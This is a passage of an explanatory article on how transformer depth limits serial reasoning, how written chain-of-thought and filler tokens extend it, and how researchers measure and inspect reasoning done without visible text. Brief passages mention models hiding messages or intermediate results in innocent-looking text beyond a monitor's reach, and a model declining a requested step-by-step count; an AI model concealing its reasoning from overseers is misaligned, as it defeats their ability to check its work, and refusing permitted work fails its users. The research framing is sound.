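| 2 | 32 | about 3 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 1 | 1,024 | about 10²¹²⁹ |

Going from ten rounds to five is feasible but requires much more width, while going to two is not feasible. Other methods may need less width than this one. The theorem applies to all of them, but it doesn't give the width required for a particular length.

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured the trade-off in their training experiments, using six-layer models with widths from 128 to 1,024. Each doubling of the width added only about seven steps to the length the models could follow, whereas adding layers multiplied it. At a width of 512, the models managed about 23 steps. If the fitted line held, a six-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to follow 310 steps, as a 24-layer model can, but four widths are too few to support a real prediction so far beyond the tested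 range.

The researchers expect that width may matter more than depth on tasks that need a lot of knowledge or split easily into parallel parts. This fits the measurements of stored facts, where the number of facts a model stored depended on its number of parameters and hardly at all on its number of layers.

Padding a prompt with blank tokens has a similar effect to adding width. A blank token carries no information, but every layer computes something at its position, so more blanks allow more work in parallel. The solution to the flight problem uses one blank token for each combination of three airports. Another suitable task is finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A list of 100 numbers contains 161,700 groups of three, and a model could check them all at once if it had enough positions.

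Padding a prompt with blank tokens does not add serial steps, because a long prompt passes through the same number of layers as a short one. Merrill and Sabharwal count blank tokens as width in their theorem, so a polynomial number of them leaves a model of fixed depth inside TC0. Such a model can follow the cups for every *n* if it uses tokens that carry a result from one pass to the next, but it can't do so with blank tokens if TC0 and NC1 differ.

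### The unproved conjecture

All the claims above about what fixed depth cannot do depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, which nobody has proved. Proving it would require showing that some problem in NC1 has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of any fixed depth. The best known bounds of this kind rule out only circuits with barely more wires than inputs.

AI systems have recently settled several old conjectures about computation. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November 2026 that VP and VNP differ. These are classes of problems for circuits that add and multiply numbers, which theorists had been trying to separate since the 1970s. The two companies had already refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles always take exponential time. In response,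 Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the VP and VNP proofs. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) had 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science by early October, but no separation of TC0 from NC1 appears in their titles.

The refutation shows that experts can be wrong about such conjectures. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, circuits of some fixed depth could follow the cups at every length. But those circuits might still be far too large to build, and a transformer might not be able to imitate them.

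A few results don't depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. Yehudai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Chen and colleagues about models in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. It shows that, if the model's width is small compared with the length of the input, *L* + 1 layers can solve some function composition tasks that *L* layers cannot, whatever their parameters. Function composition is a chain of lookups, like finding Ann's manager and then that person's manager, with a separate directory for each step. This limit might not apply to a wide enough model, so the proof covers a much narrower range of widths than the conditional theorem does.

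### Long inputs and hard cases

Even if the conjecture is true, the theorems only show that a model of fixed depth must eventually fail as inputs get longer. They don't give the length at which a 60-layer model starts to fail. The formula for the cups gives a length that 60 layers can certainly handle, but a better method might handle longer inputs. For any maximum length, some network of fixed depth can solve the task, if only by storing every answer.

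The theorems also concern models that are right on every input. In a real airline network, most pairs of airports are only two or three flights apart. A shallow model that checked only short routes would fail on just the few pairs that need a long chain of connections, so its average score would still be high.

The cups allow less of this. Anyone can disguise a difficult list of rearrangements as a random one by adding a random shuffle after each step and undoing it at the start of the next. The final arrangement stays the same, or differs by one known shuffle. A model that was right on 99% of random lists could solve any list by trying several disguises and taking the most common answer. A fixed-depth circuit can also do the disguising and voting. So if fixed-depth circuits can't solve the hardest long lists, they can't reach 99% accuracy on random ones either.

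The theorems also don't show what a language model learns. The models in the cup experiments were trained only on that task and were given the right answer at every step. Training on ordinary text is much less likely to teach a model to combine swaps in pairs. Csordás and colleagues found little sign that large models use their later layers for later steps of a problem. A 60-layer model might therefore fail on a list of 50 swaps, even though 60 layers are enough for 8,192 swaps.

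### Why long multiplication is a poor test of depth

Addition and multiplication are both in TC0, so the theorems do not rule them out for models of fixed depth. Language models often make mistakes when they multiply long numbers without writing out the steps, but this does not prove that they lack the depth.

A circuit can work out all the carries in an addition at the same time, even though a carry can travel the whole length of a number, as it does in 99,999 + 1. A carry reaches a given column if the digits in some column to its right add up to 10 or more and the digits in every column in between add up to exactly 9. This condition depends only on the digits of the two numbers, so the circuit can check it for each column without waiting for the carry from the column next to it.

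Multiplying two long numbers produces a stack of rows to add up. If the numbers are in binary, threshold gates can count the ones in every column at once. With 1,000 rows, no count is above 1,000, so each fits in ten binary digits, and writing the digits in their proper columns leaves ten rows. Repeating this leaves four rows, then three, then two, which the method for carries can add. A more careful version of this counting method takes the same number of rounds for numbers of any length.

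A particular model may still have too few layers for the method, or need more positions than the prompt provides. Training may also have taught it a different method. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments by Hu and colleagues in which models did worse when a sum involved carries. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models were matching new sums to similar ones they had already seen. A model that works this way would fail on unfamiliar long numbers however many layers it had. To find out whether a model fails because it has too few layers, researchers would have to train models that differ only in number of layers and compare how far each one gets, as Merrill and Sabharwal did with rearrangements.

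## How writing out the steps gets round the limit

A model needs very few layers to follow the cups if it can write down the new arrangement after each swap and work from what it has written. Suppose each of the 120 arrangements has its own token, so the model writes 1,024 tokens for a list of 1,024 swaps. For each token, it uses attention to find the last arrangement it wrote and the next swap in the list. The feed-forward part can then apply the swap using a table of 1,200 results, one for each combination of the 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps.

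No step is harder than the one before, however long the list gets. Combining swaps in pairs took 45 layers for 1,024 swaps, and four more each time the number of swaps doubled. A model that writes out each step can use the same few layers for 1,024 swaps or a million, provided it can track its position in the list.

The written tokens serve as memory, because the latest arrangement contains everything about the earlier swaps that still matters. They also add depth, because each written arrangement goes back into the model at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. The tokens carry little information from one pass to the next, but it is enough here, because one arrangement out of 120 takes only about 7 bits to specify.

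Writing out the steps also works where pairing fails. A model can run a program with 100 bits of memory one step at a time, without a table of all the program's states. At each step it can write only the bits that have changed, because earlier tokens stay in the text and the model can use attention to look up the latest value of any other bit.

### How much a given number of steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out in their 2023 paper how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it writes before answering. They compared it with a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a tape. By writing *t* tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate *t* steps of such a machine. For an input of length *n*, this gives:

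| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Hardly anything more |
| About *n* | Every regular language, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

For an input of a million tokens, log *n* is about 20, and Li and colleagues explain why 20 extra passes through the network add so little. If each written token is a yes or a no, 20 tokens can form only about a million different texts. A circuit can try all of them at once, check which one the model would write, and keep the answer that follows from it. This takes many more gates but only a fixed number of extra levels, so the problem stays in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's looser bound allows for a small gain, but they know of no problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help.

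The last row of the table covers a very wide range of problems, but "polynomial" can mean *n*³, which is a billion tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes will often be impractical.

The limits on what a model can do hold for standard transformers, but the proofs that a model can reach those limits assume an idealized attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. The proofs also assume two small changes to the standard design. Attention at each position must exclude that position's own token, and each layer must be able to pick out part of a vector before rescaling it, whereas a standard layer rescales the whole vector.

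Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. A transformer that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, however deep the circuit is. Each token is the output of one gate, which the model computes by looking up the gate's inputs and applying AND, OR or NOT. The numbers inside the model can have a fixed number of bits, and its width only has to grow with log *n*. However, the vectors that mark each position in the text store the circuit's wiring, so each input length needs its own network. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one network for all lengths.

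### Shallow models that write

Written steps could help a model by giving it more information about the task during training, even if they added no depth. Li and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this effect from the effect of added depth. Two groups of models were trained on the same worked examples. The first group learned to write the intermediate results and read them back. The second learned to produce the same results, one at each position of the input, but could not read back what it produced.

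On rearrangements of five objects, models that could not read their results back mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing the object in each place. Models that wrote out the steps did well, even with few layers. The same was true of two other tasks that theorists believe to be serial. One was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. A single layer was enough when the model wrote down each square. Another task, adding up numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, is in TC0. Shallow models did it well without writing out steps on inputs of moderate length, though writing still helped on long ones.

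*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes four-layer transformers trained on lists of rearrangements, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps of five items can produce. When the models wrote out their steps, they got every list right, up to 128 rearrangements long. When the researchers replaced those steps with filler or random tokens just before the models answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Guessing would give 1.7%, so the models had kept no usable result outside the text.

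When He and colleagues trained models to skip steps, writing only every second result or fewer, the models did no better than chance. Too little depth can't be the reason, because similar four-layer models could combine about 30 rearrangements in a single pass if they had been given the right result at every position during training. More likely, the models that skipped steps never learned how to get from one written result to the next.

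Large general-purpose models benefit much less reliably from writing out steps than these specialized models do. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same problem in words, describing an object that turns from one of 60 named orientations to another, with a full table for every turn. Without written reasoning, the model scored at most 3%. With it, the model solved 62% of the four-turn problems but only 29% of the eight-turn ones, although in theory it could handle thousands of turns. Written reasoning shorter than about 512 tokens did not help. This is a harsh test, since looking up names in long tables is probably error-prone in itself, but it shows how far a model can fall short of what its design allows.

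He and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning partway through problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and made it answer at once. With the first quarter of its reasoning, the model solved 13% of the problems, and the correct answer already appeared in that text for 16%. With half, the figures were 33% and 38%, and with three-quarters, 60% and 68%. So the model seldom gave a correct answer that it had not already written down, and it usually had to write most of its reasoning before that answer appeared.

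### Where the steps come from

The results so far show what a transformer could compute with the right parameters. Eran Malach asked how much of this power comes from the transformer and how much from writing out the steps. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Malach replaced the transformer with a linear predictor, which is about the simplest predictor there is. It gives each possible next token a score, a weighted sum of the tokens so far, and picks the token with the highest score. It has no attention and no hidden layers.

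Such a predictor can't even compute "exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1" in one step, because no weighted sum of *a* and *b* is high when exactly one of them is 1 and low when both or neither are. It can if it first writes a token *c*, which is 1 if *a* + *b* is at least 1.5 and 0 otherwise. This makes *c* equal 1 only when both *a* and *b* are 1. The predictor then answers 1 if *a* + *b* − 2*c* is at least 0.5. When both are 1, this sum is 2 − 2 = 0, so the answer is 0.

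Picking the highest-scoring token is a yes-or-no decision, so each token works like a threshold gate. A linear predictor can therefore compute any threshold circuit by writing one token per gate. Every function that a computer can calculate efficiently has a threshold circuit of reasonable size, so a linear predictor can compute all of them.

Malach also proves that the predictor can learn to do this from examples. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can efficiently learn every such function from questions and answers alone. But if the training text also contains the intermediate tokens, the predictor only has to learn one linear rule for each position, based on the tokens before it, and simple methods can do that.

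In a parity problem, for example, the model must say whether a hidden selection of *n* bits contains an odd number of ones. Gradient-based training on answers alone needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps, or about a billion for 30 bits. The task becomes easy to learn with a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log *n*.

Malach tried this on multiplying two four-digit numbers, using a small network of 775 million parameters without attention. The training text spelled out the school method digit by digit. On new pairs of numbers, the network got 96.9% of products exactly right, the same as a 7-billion-parameter transformer trained for arithmetic. GPT-4 got 5.3% right, but the comparison is uneven because it hadn't been trained on this method. A 70-million-parameter transformer trained on the same text did much worse than Malach's network, so the text alone doesn't explain the network's accuracy.

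All of this holds only if the training text contains the steps. In the proof, the text comes from a predictor that already computes the function, so somebody has to have a working procedure before the model can learn it. Any schoolteacher can supply one for long multiplication, but nobody can write down a complete list of small steps for finding a new proof or diagnosing an unusual illness. Human writing also leaves out most of the steps. A published proof rarely includes failed attempts or steps that seemed too obvious to mention.

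Reinforcement learning is a way to find missing steps. The model tries many chains of reasoning, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this allows training on tasks too long for people to demonstrate affordably.

But training can only reward a chain that the model has produced at least once. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, about one attempt in a million succeeds. At 90% per step, about one in eight does. This is presumably why developers start from a model that has already learned to imitate human reasoning. In a small-scale version of this approach by He and colleagues, models learned first from worked examples and then from rewards for the final answer alone. They got 71–80% of lists of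 32 rearrangements right, but still fell to chance when the researchers erased the text, so rewarding only the answer had not taught them to do the work without writing it out.

### How many tokens a task needs

Each written token requires another forward pass, so developers want the text to be as short as possible. For the cups, He and colleagues prove that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of tokens is enough for lists of every length, no matter how the model was trained. Their proof does not show how fast the number has to grow.

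Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, get more exact figures by assuming a tighter limit on the model. They assume that wherever the input is split in two, only a short summary of the first part can reach the second, plus the contents of a few tokens that attention picks out. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros. If the summary is too short to give the number of ones in the first part, some first parts with different counts will have the same summary. The summary doesn't change as the model writes, so the model can tell these first parts apart only by looking up more tokens, a few for each token it writes. It therefore has to write a number of tokens proportional to the length of the string.

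They prove the same for two other tasks: finding two numbers in a list that, added to the last number, give a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a list of one-way flights contains a route. For the second task, the minimum length of the text grows with the number of flights. But a long input does not always need a long text. Following a chain of ten references through a directory takes about ten tokens, whether the directory has a hundred entries or a million.

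The assumption is debatable. A single threshold gate can compare the number of ones and zeros in a string of any length, so circuit theory does not rule out a transformer doing this in one pass. It is better to read the assumption as a guess about what trained models can do reliably, and the experiments support that guess. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 quickly fell to chance on all three tasks as the inputs grew from 5 items to 101. With reasoning, it was almost always right, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly linearly with the length of the input. When Tomlinson and colleagues had it reason in exactly 50 or 100 words, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. For the number and flight tasks with 101 items, 200 words were enough.

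In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) limit the model differently, by letting each attention calculation read only one token. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, the number of written steps needed for multiplication then grows at least in proportion to the length of the numbers, even though multiplication is in TC0. This fits real models' trouble with long multiplication better than the circuit theorems do.

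Models can also use far more tokens than they need, and they may not follow a simple procedure even when one is available. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens about a string of 101 bits and was right only about three-quarters of the time. GPT-5.2, told to count the 1s step by step in its visible answer, often declined or gave a wrong total without showing the steps.

Some tasks gain almost nothing from written steps. Tomlinson and colleagues found that models could pick the largest number in a list, or tell whether two strings were identical, almost perfectly without reasoning. When allowed to reason, the models did not write more for longer inputs. These tasks fit the theory well. To find the largest number in a list, for instance, a model needs to know only the largest number in the first half before it reads the second. The researchers expect the same of sorting messages into categories,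 passing requests to the right department and extracting details from a document, but they did not test this. Recalling obscure facts also gains little, as the tests of stored knowledge showed.

### When one wrong step spoils the rest

Errors compound over a long chain of written steps. In the cup task, one wrong arrangement makes every later one wrong, unless a second mistake undoes the first. Sinha and colleagues ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to *s*. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the answer is ln *s* / ln *p*.

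| Accuracy per step | Chance that 1,024 steps are all right | Steps until the chance is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 36% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Making a tenth as many errors lets a model work ten times as long.

Real models do worse than the formula, because their accuracy drops as they go. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of common words, each with a number. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes in 15 turns.

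Two things could explain the decline. The conversation gets longer, which could make it harder to use, and it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, kept the length the same, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more the models made. With a perfect history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost always right at turn 100, so size largely solved the problem of length but not the problem of errors.

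The researchers suggest that this comes from training on next-token prediction. A text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, so a model trained to continue text will tend to do the same.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total in the history was wrong. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may weaken a model's tendency to continue the text. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. Its reasoning also did not refer back to its old answers. Removing the history helped ordinary models too, which supports the second reason. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not fix the problem, and asking them to check their answers fixed it only partly.

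Reasoning also allowed much longer runs within one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than a handful of words without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. GPT-5 had the best result in 2025, at 2,176. By the formula above, that requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. Adding up a list is in TC0, so the task does not strictly require serial steps, but the models evidently needed them in practice.

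The formula assumes that a model never corrects itself, but a model that writes out its steps can go back over them and fix errors. If it makes one error in 1,000 steps but finds and fixes nine out of ten errors, its chance of getting 1,024 steps right rises from 36% to 90%.

Checking can also be much easier than solving. A checker can test whether each written arrangement of the cups follows from the previous one and the swap between them, and it can test all 1,024 at the same time. So a shallow model can verify in one pass a result it could not have found in one pass. As He and colleagues note, this works only if each step follows directly from a few earlier ones. If the text skips a long stretch of serial work, the checker has to redo that work.

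### Voting on every step

In late 2025 a team led by Cognizant AI Lab corrected errors so thoroughly that a language model completed more than a million steps without a mistake (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that try to write the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

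The researchers used a separate call to the model for every move. In each call, the model received only the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, so it never had a long history to read. It had to give the next move and the resulting positions.

For each move they asked the model several times and accepted the first answer to get three votes more than any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is one competing wrong answer, the right one wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

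*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 99.9% and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. Without voting, the chance would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. Voting requires only moderate extra computation, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The full run still took over three million calls.

Each vote has to be about a small step. Two attempts at a long stretch of moves seldom agree on every move, so the number of attempts needed for a clear winner grows exponentially with the length of the stretch. This may also be why Sinha and colleagues saw only marginal gains from voting on final answers for the running totals.

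Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. In a trial where the model attempted 10,000 moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, some moves were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds. The researchers reduced this problem by throwing away any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones.

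The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small one that does not reason before answering. Meyerson and colleagues chose it because, at least for carrying out known instructions, using it with many checks would cost less than using the more accurate models they tried. They also see a safety advantage, since each call has a narrow task and people can inspect everything passed between calls.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step had exactly one right answer, and votes could be compared character by character. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve it. Most work lacks these features. Two good paragraphs of a legal brief won't match word for word, and nobody can say beforehand how many steps it takes to find a bug. In preliminary runs on long multiplication, the researchers also had models propose and vote on ways to split up the problem,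 with promising results. They leave open which important tasks can't be split into such small steps, or would take too much computation to split.

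## How much models can do without writing anything down

Researchers test what a model can do without a chain of thought by making it answer immediately and comparing its success on questions with how long those questions take people.

### Difficulty in minutes

Most of these tests report a 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model gets right half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, first used the measure for software tasks on which models could reason freely. Each question has a human time *t*, and researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's right and wrong answers:

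chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of a correct answer is one half, so *h* is the horizon. The number *s* describes how quickly success falls as questions get longer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports one fit for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with an *h* of 18.7 minutes and an *s* of 0.55. On that curve, the model correctly answers about 78% of questions that take a person two minutes and about 22% of those that take three hours. It reaches 80% only on questions that take a minute and a half or less, so a model can fail many questions well below its horizon.

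The result also depends on which questions the test includes. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks, it acknowledged that this slightly changed what it was estimating.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-5.5

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises *Think Fast*, a paper the three published with colleagues in June 2026. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use, and skills that matter for safety, such as hiding messages in ordinary text. The 37 benchmarks later used to test Astra contain about 29,000 questions. The researchers instructed the models to answer immediately, using a different prompt for each benchmark, and restricted the output format so that the models could not write out any reasoning before the answer.

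The human time for a question is the average time a person takes to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and the researchers timed people on others in small trials. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and used its estimates. These estimates are a weak point, but the trend stayed roughly the same when the researchers kept only questions with measured times.

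Their second measure involved no people. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, tried each question eight times, and the researchers recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used to reach a correct answer. They dropped questions it never solved.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. This means that, without writing any reasoning, it could correctly answer half of the questions on which o3-mini wrote roughly two pages. Much of what o3-mini writes is grammar, repetition and checking, so the result doesn't imply that GPT-5.5 fitted 1,500 serial steps into a forward pass.

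Without written reasoning, the time horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. METR found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks with written reasoning. Over two years, the horizon would grow fourfold at the first rate and sixteenfold at the second. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since then have come from written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ as well as the conditions. The time horizons themselves are also uncertain, and the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

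These figures are harder to interpret because a question that takes a person ten minutes of thought may require none from a model whose training text contained the answer. Ward and colleagues include some questions of simple recall and say that their headline figure tracks reasoning well but imperfectly.

They describe the figure as a lower bound on what a model could work out without visible reasoning. Reasoning models rarely have to answer in one token, so the test format may lower their scores, and better prompts could raise them. A model might also learn to hide useful intermediate results in innocent-looking text, which these tests don't allow.

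### Contest problems

Ward and colleagues built on earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, which covered only mathematics. In December 2025, Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes, with a doubling time of nine months. The minutes are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a strong American high-school student who has qualified for the AIME contest would take. An average adult would need longer, so 3.5 of these minutes probably represent more work than 3.5 minutes in *Think Fast*.

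The problems come mostly from American middle-school contests and little-known Hungarian ones. In one, police want to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, and the task is to count the ways to do it. Opus 4.5 gave the right answer, 105, without writing any working. It did not correctly count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, of which there are eight.

Greenblatt chose obscure contests because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorized answers to the famous ones. Without writing anything down, it correctly answered 80–90% of past AIME problems and problems from two other well-known collections, and it did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. If it had been working out the answers, it should have made more mistakes on harder problems, as it did on the obscure contests.

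Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on this collection, about the same as Opus 4.5's 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the same period, scored 27%.

### Chains of facts

Questions that chain facts together are a better test of how many steps in a row a model can take than mathematics problems, which mix many kinds of work. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" has two steps, because the model must recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

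Early results were hard to interpret because a model may have seen both facts side by side in its training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing anything down, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) used real facts again, but paired ones that seldom occur together. It also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which are so common that they are almost another name for the person. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones. Guessing the most likely answer would score under 5%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four steps. The Gemini figures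 are slightly less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt marked responses wrong if they came back with reasoning, but the service might not always have returned the reasoning.

Results were inconsistent even among questions of the same form. When asked for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly when N was Pushkin's age at death (37, so Nebraska) but failed when N was the atomic number of nickel (28, so Texas).

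Models were much better at adding facts than at chaining them. Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time when it had to add two numbers, such as an age at death and an atomic number, but only 7% of the time when it had to name the element whose atomic number was such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. A model can recall both numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum, which may come too late in its layers.

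Much of the difficulty seems to come from recalling facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with every fact it might need, so each step only required finding a matching entry. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and more than three-quarters of the four-step ones.

### Counting to 300 before answering

Those scores for chained facts were measured with filler tokens in the prompt. After the question, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300, which carried no useful information, before the model had to answer. This nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-step questions. Without the numbers, it scored 18% on those and 46% on two-step questions.

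The gain was smaller on the contest problems. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Dots, lorem ipsum text, and repeating the problem five times all worked about equally well. Repetition raised the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3 in the models that could benefit.

One reader suggested that the prompt might simply be making the model answer more carefully. Greenblatt tested this by announcing filler tokens and then leaving them out, and Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, almost the same as before. With the tokens but no announcement, it scored 50.4%, so the improvement came from the tokens themselves.

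Older models gained nothing from filler. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots in a commercial model and saw no benefit. A year later Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only after training on a task that splits into parallel parts. In Greenblatt's tests, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all stayed within a point of their original scores on the contest problems. Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the first model with a measurable gain, which came from repeating the problem. Nobody seems to have trained these models to use filler, and the ability went unnoticed for more than a year.

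The effect of filler is also inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 53% on generated arithmetic, 32% with filler added, and 68% when the problem was repeated instead. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In one set-up for four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while the names of animals, fruits or colours cut it almost to zero. A developer who tried only one kind of filler could easily miss a model's ability to benefit from filler.

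It is surprising that blank tokens help with chains of facts at all, since they add room for parallel work but no serial steps. Greenblatt notes that more parallel work can still help with a serial problem. For instance, a model might retrieve each fact more reliably, or in an earlier layer, which would leave more layers for the next step.

### What the dots contain

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for this unwritten work inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). It prints only the answer, but if it recalls the two numbers first, they should be somewhere in its activations.

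The main tool was the logit lens, which converts vectors from earlier layers into token probabilities in the same way the model converts the last layer's vector. The result shows roughly what each vector contains. Over the first few dots, it was most often the first number. The second number appeared over later dots, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

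A readable number might still play no part in the answer, so Brauer and colleagues also copied data between questions. They ran the model on pairs of questions, such as two composers' ages at death, each plus 93, and copied what later positions can read from the dots in the first run into the second. With 100 dots, this typically raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the task with two atomic numbers, copying only the 12 dots where the first number was readable produced 93% of the shift from copying all the dots.

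In another task, the model solves a short chain of equations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Adding dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61%. With or without dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers, from the early ones in lower layers to the answer near the top. As the theory would predict, the dots seem to spread the work of one pass over more positions without adding sequential steps. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

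Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance:

1. They recorded the vector at every layer and every filler position.
2. They applied the logit lens to the upper half of the layers and subtracted the average over many questions, which removes tokens that show up whatever the question is.
3. They added up the scores for each token across positions and kept the top 50.
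4. They gave this list to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the question or the answer, and asked what the model had been thinking about.

For questions that the model answered correctly, the right values were among the top two tokens in 35–85% of cases, depending on the task and model. With Claude's interpretation, the figure rose to 82–94%.

Claude relied heavily on context. On the two-number task with DeepSeek V3, Claude's success fell from 82% to 36% when the researchers removed all the words from the list and left only the numbers. When they kept the words but replaced the true numbers with random ones, Claude still scored 39%, presumably because it could work out the atomic number 74 from a trace of "tungsten". On the equations, which contain no such clues, Claude added nothing to the plain list.

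The hidden values in these tasks are numbers, cities or elements, and the models had no reason to conceal them. No single token represents an intention to deceive, and a model under pressure to hide its reasoning might store it in a form that the logit lens can't read. The method also needs full access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for commercial models. Within those limits, researchers can still inspect reasoning that is absent from the text.

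### GPT-6 Astra

The slow trend broke in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes without a chain of thought, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same test. At one doubling every 373 days, that increase would have taken more than three years.

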